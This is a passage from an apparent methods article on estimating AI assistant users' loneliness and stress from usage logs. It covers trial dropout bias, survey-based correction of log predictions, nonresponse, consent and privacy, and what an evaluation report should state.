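Unequal dropout is a bigger concern. People could earn 80 dollars for fourteen days without AI but only 5.71 dollars for one day, and 86% of the fourteen-day group completed that last survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Making dropout equal would mean removing 13.6% of the fourteen-day group's respondents. By a rough calculation, the group's average would fall by about 0.25 standard deviations if these were the loneliest respondents and rise by as much if they were the least lonely. The effect could therefore lie anywhere between −0.35 and +0.15, even before sampling error. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, and that anyone who stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the fourteen-day group. Both ends are extreme cases, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted people to account for dropout. The effect may well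 be real, but the evidence for it is less secure than one would expect from random assignment.

Participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to give up. At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group reported spending significantly less time on AI than the other group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, logged use did not differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps people who had gone two weeks without AI wanted to report a lasting change, and the same wish could bias their answers about loneliness. But the logged estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real drop in use.

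People who reported using AI for longer each day gained no more from giving it up than others did, but people with older accounts gained more. A provider could not have used daily minutes alone to identify the people who became less lonely without its product. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether this holds for light users.

### Surveying a random sample of logged users

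Often a provider only wants to know how its users are doing on average. It can then combine predictions for everyone with answers from a few. Suppose a model predicts stress scores from the logs of 10,000 users, and the predictions average 15.0. The provider surveys a random 500 of them. The predictions for these 500 average 15.1, but their answers average 16.3, so the model is 1.2 points too low. The corrected average for all users is

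15.0 + (16.3 − 15.1) = 16.2

The survey answers correct the model's average error, and the logs adjust for the fact that the 500 surveyed users happened to have slightly higher predictions than everyone else. Because those users were chosen at random, the correction works on average even if the model predicts very poorly. Without the survey, the provider would have reported 15.0.

The logs can make the result more precise, but only if they predict the answers well. The survey average alone has a variance of

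(1 − n/N) × Var(Y) / n

where n is the 500 people surveyed, N the 10,000 users and Y the answers. For the corrected average, the variance of Y − F replaces that of Y, where F is the prediction. If the predictions are properly scaled, so that a one-point higher prediction goes with a one-point higher answer on average, then

Var(Y − F) = (1 − r²) × Var(Y)

and the share of variance saved is r², the squared correlation between predictions and answers. The table assumes that the answers have a standard deviation of 7.

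| Correlation r | Variance saved | 95% margin of error | Answers needed without logs for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | ±0.60 | 500 |
| 0.13 | 1.7% | ±0.59 | 508 |
| 0.5 | 25% | ±0.52 | 656 |
| 0.7 | 49% | ±0.43 | 936 |

Together, the logs add as much information as eight more completed questionnaires if negative browsing correlates with symptoms as strongly as Kelly and Sharot found, and as much as over 400 more if the correlation is 0.7.

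Badly scaled predictions can make the estimate less precise than one that ignores the logs. If r is 0.13 but the predictions vary as much as the answers do, the variance of Y − F is 2 × (1 − 0.13) = 1.74 times that of Y. The provider can avoid this by multiplying the adjustment by the slope from a regression of answers on predictions. Here the slope is 0.13, and the estimate becomes 16.3 + 0.13 × (15.0 − 15.1), or about 16.3.

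The correction applies only to one group and one period. If the predictions average 14.5 the next month, the provider needs a new survey and can't just add 1.2 again, because a new feature may have changed how people use the assistant without changing how they feel. The 1.2 points also can't correct any single user's score.

### When half the sample doesn't answer

The example assumed that everyone in the sample replied. Suppose instead that the provider invited 1,000 random users and 500 answered. The error in the corrected average is then

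share who did not answer × (average gap among those who answered − average gap among those who did not)

where the gap is a person's true score minus the prediction. The people who answered have a gap of 1.2. If the others are more stressed and have a gap of 3.2, the error is 0.5 × (1.2 − 3.2) = −1.0, and the true average is 17.2 instead of 16.2. That is well outside the margin of error, which covers only the luck of the draw.

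The provider has logs for the people who did not answer, so it can check whether they use the assistant differently. But if the logs barely predict stress, the two groups could have similar logs and still differ in stress. A better check is to vary the payment at random, as Gilsbach and colleagues did for tracking. If a higher payment brings in many more people and the average score stays the same, reluctant users are probably not very different from eager ones. The provider could also pick fifty of the people who did not answer at random, phone them and offer more money. Fifty answers from this group would reveal more about the bias than another five hundred from people who reply to the first email.

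### What consent and privacy allow

A log of when someone used an assistant is much more sensitive once it is linked to their depression score. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category, which organisations may process only under certain exceptions, including explicit consent and, with safeguards, scientific research.

In the Yuna study, an ethics board waived informed consent because the risk was minimal. The researchers used existing data without identifying details, and the app's terms allowed research. Such a waiver is easier to defend for ratings people had already given a mental health app than for a new questionnaire linked to a general assistant. Someone who uses an assistant to fix her emails has no reason to expect that anyone will compare those emails with her answers about depression.

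Shimgekar and colleagues asked each participant for consent, and their ethics application included an assessment of the risks to participants' data. They stored email addresses separately from the research data, which carried only a code, and removed names and places from the text before analysis. Their agreement for the language model excluded the data from training. They monitored the conversations for signs of acute distress so that they could contact the person. Contacting someone requires matching the code to a participant, so a study that offers this protection can't make its data fully anonymous.

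Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by linking less data. At the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues made sharing usage data optional and asked for measures such as message counts and time spent. A provider could also send such counts to a university under a random code for each user, and users could submit their answers under the same code. The university could then match the two without receiving any messages, and the provider would not see the health answers.

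Asking permission to use people's logs makes the linked sample smaller and perhaps less typical. In the abstention trial, 74% of those who answered the follow-up shared their usage data, or 52% of everyone randomised. The bias can go in either direction. People in distress may want to keep their use private, but the Character.AI users who donated their chats were less happy than those who did not.

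### What an evaluation report should state

McAlister and colleagues followed STROBE, a general checklist for reporting observational studies. A report that draws conclusions about wellbeing from usage logs should also state six things, filled in here for the invented survey, which had a correlation of 0.13 and 500 replies to 1,000 invitations. If a classifier supplies the labels, the error rates should include its sensitivity and specificity, and the report should give the number of users or conversations in the test.

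| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct | Perceived stress over the past month |
| Reference measure | Users' own answers to the ten-item Perceived Stress Scale |
| Coverage | Use of one account on all devices, but no rival assistants; half of the invited users answered |
| Error rates | Predictions correlate 0.13 with the answers and are 1.2 points too low on average |
| Time window | Logs and answers both cover the 30 days before the survey |
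| Level of analysis | The average of 10,000 users, not individual scores or changes over time |
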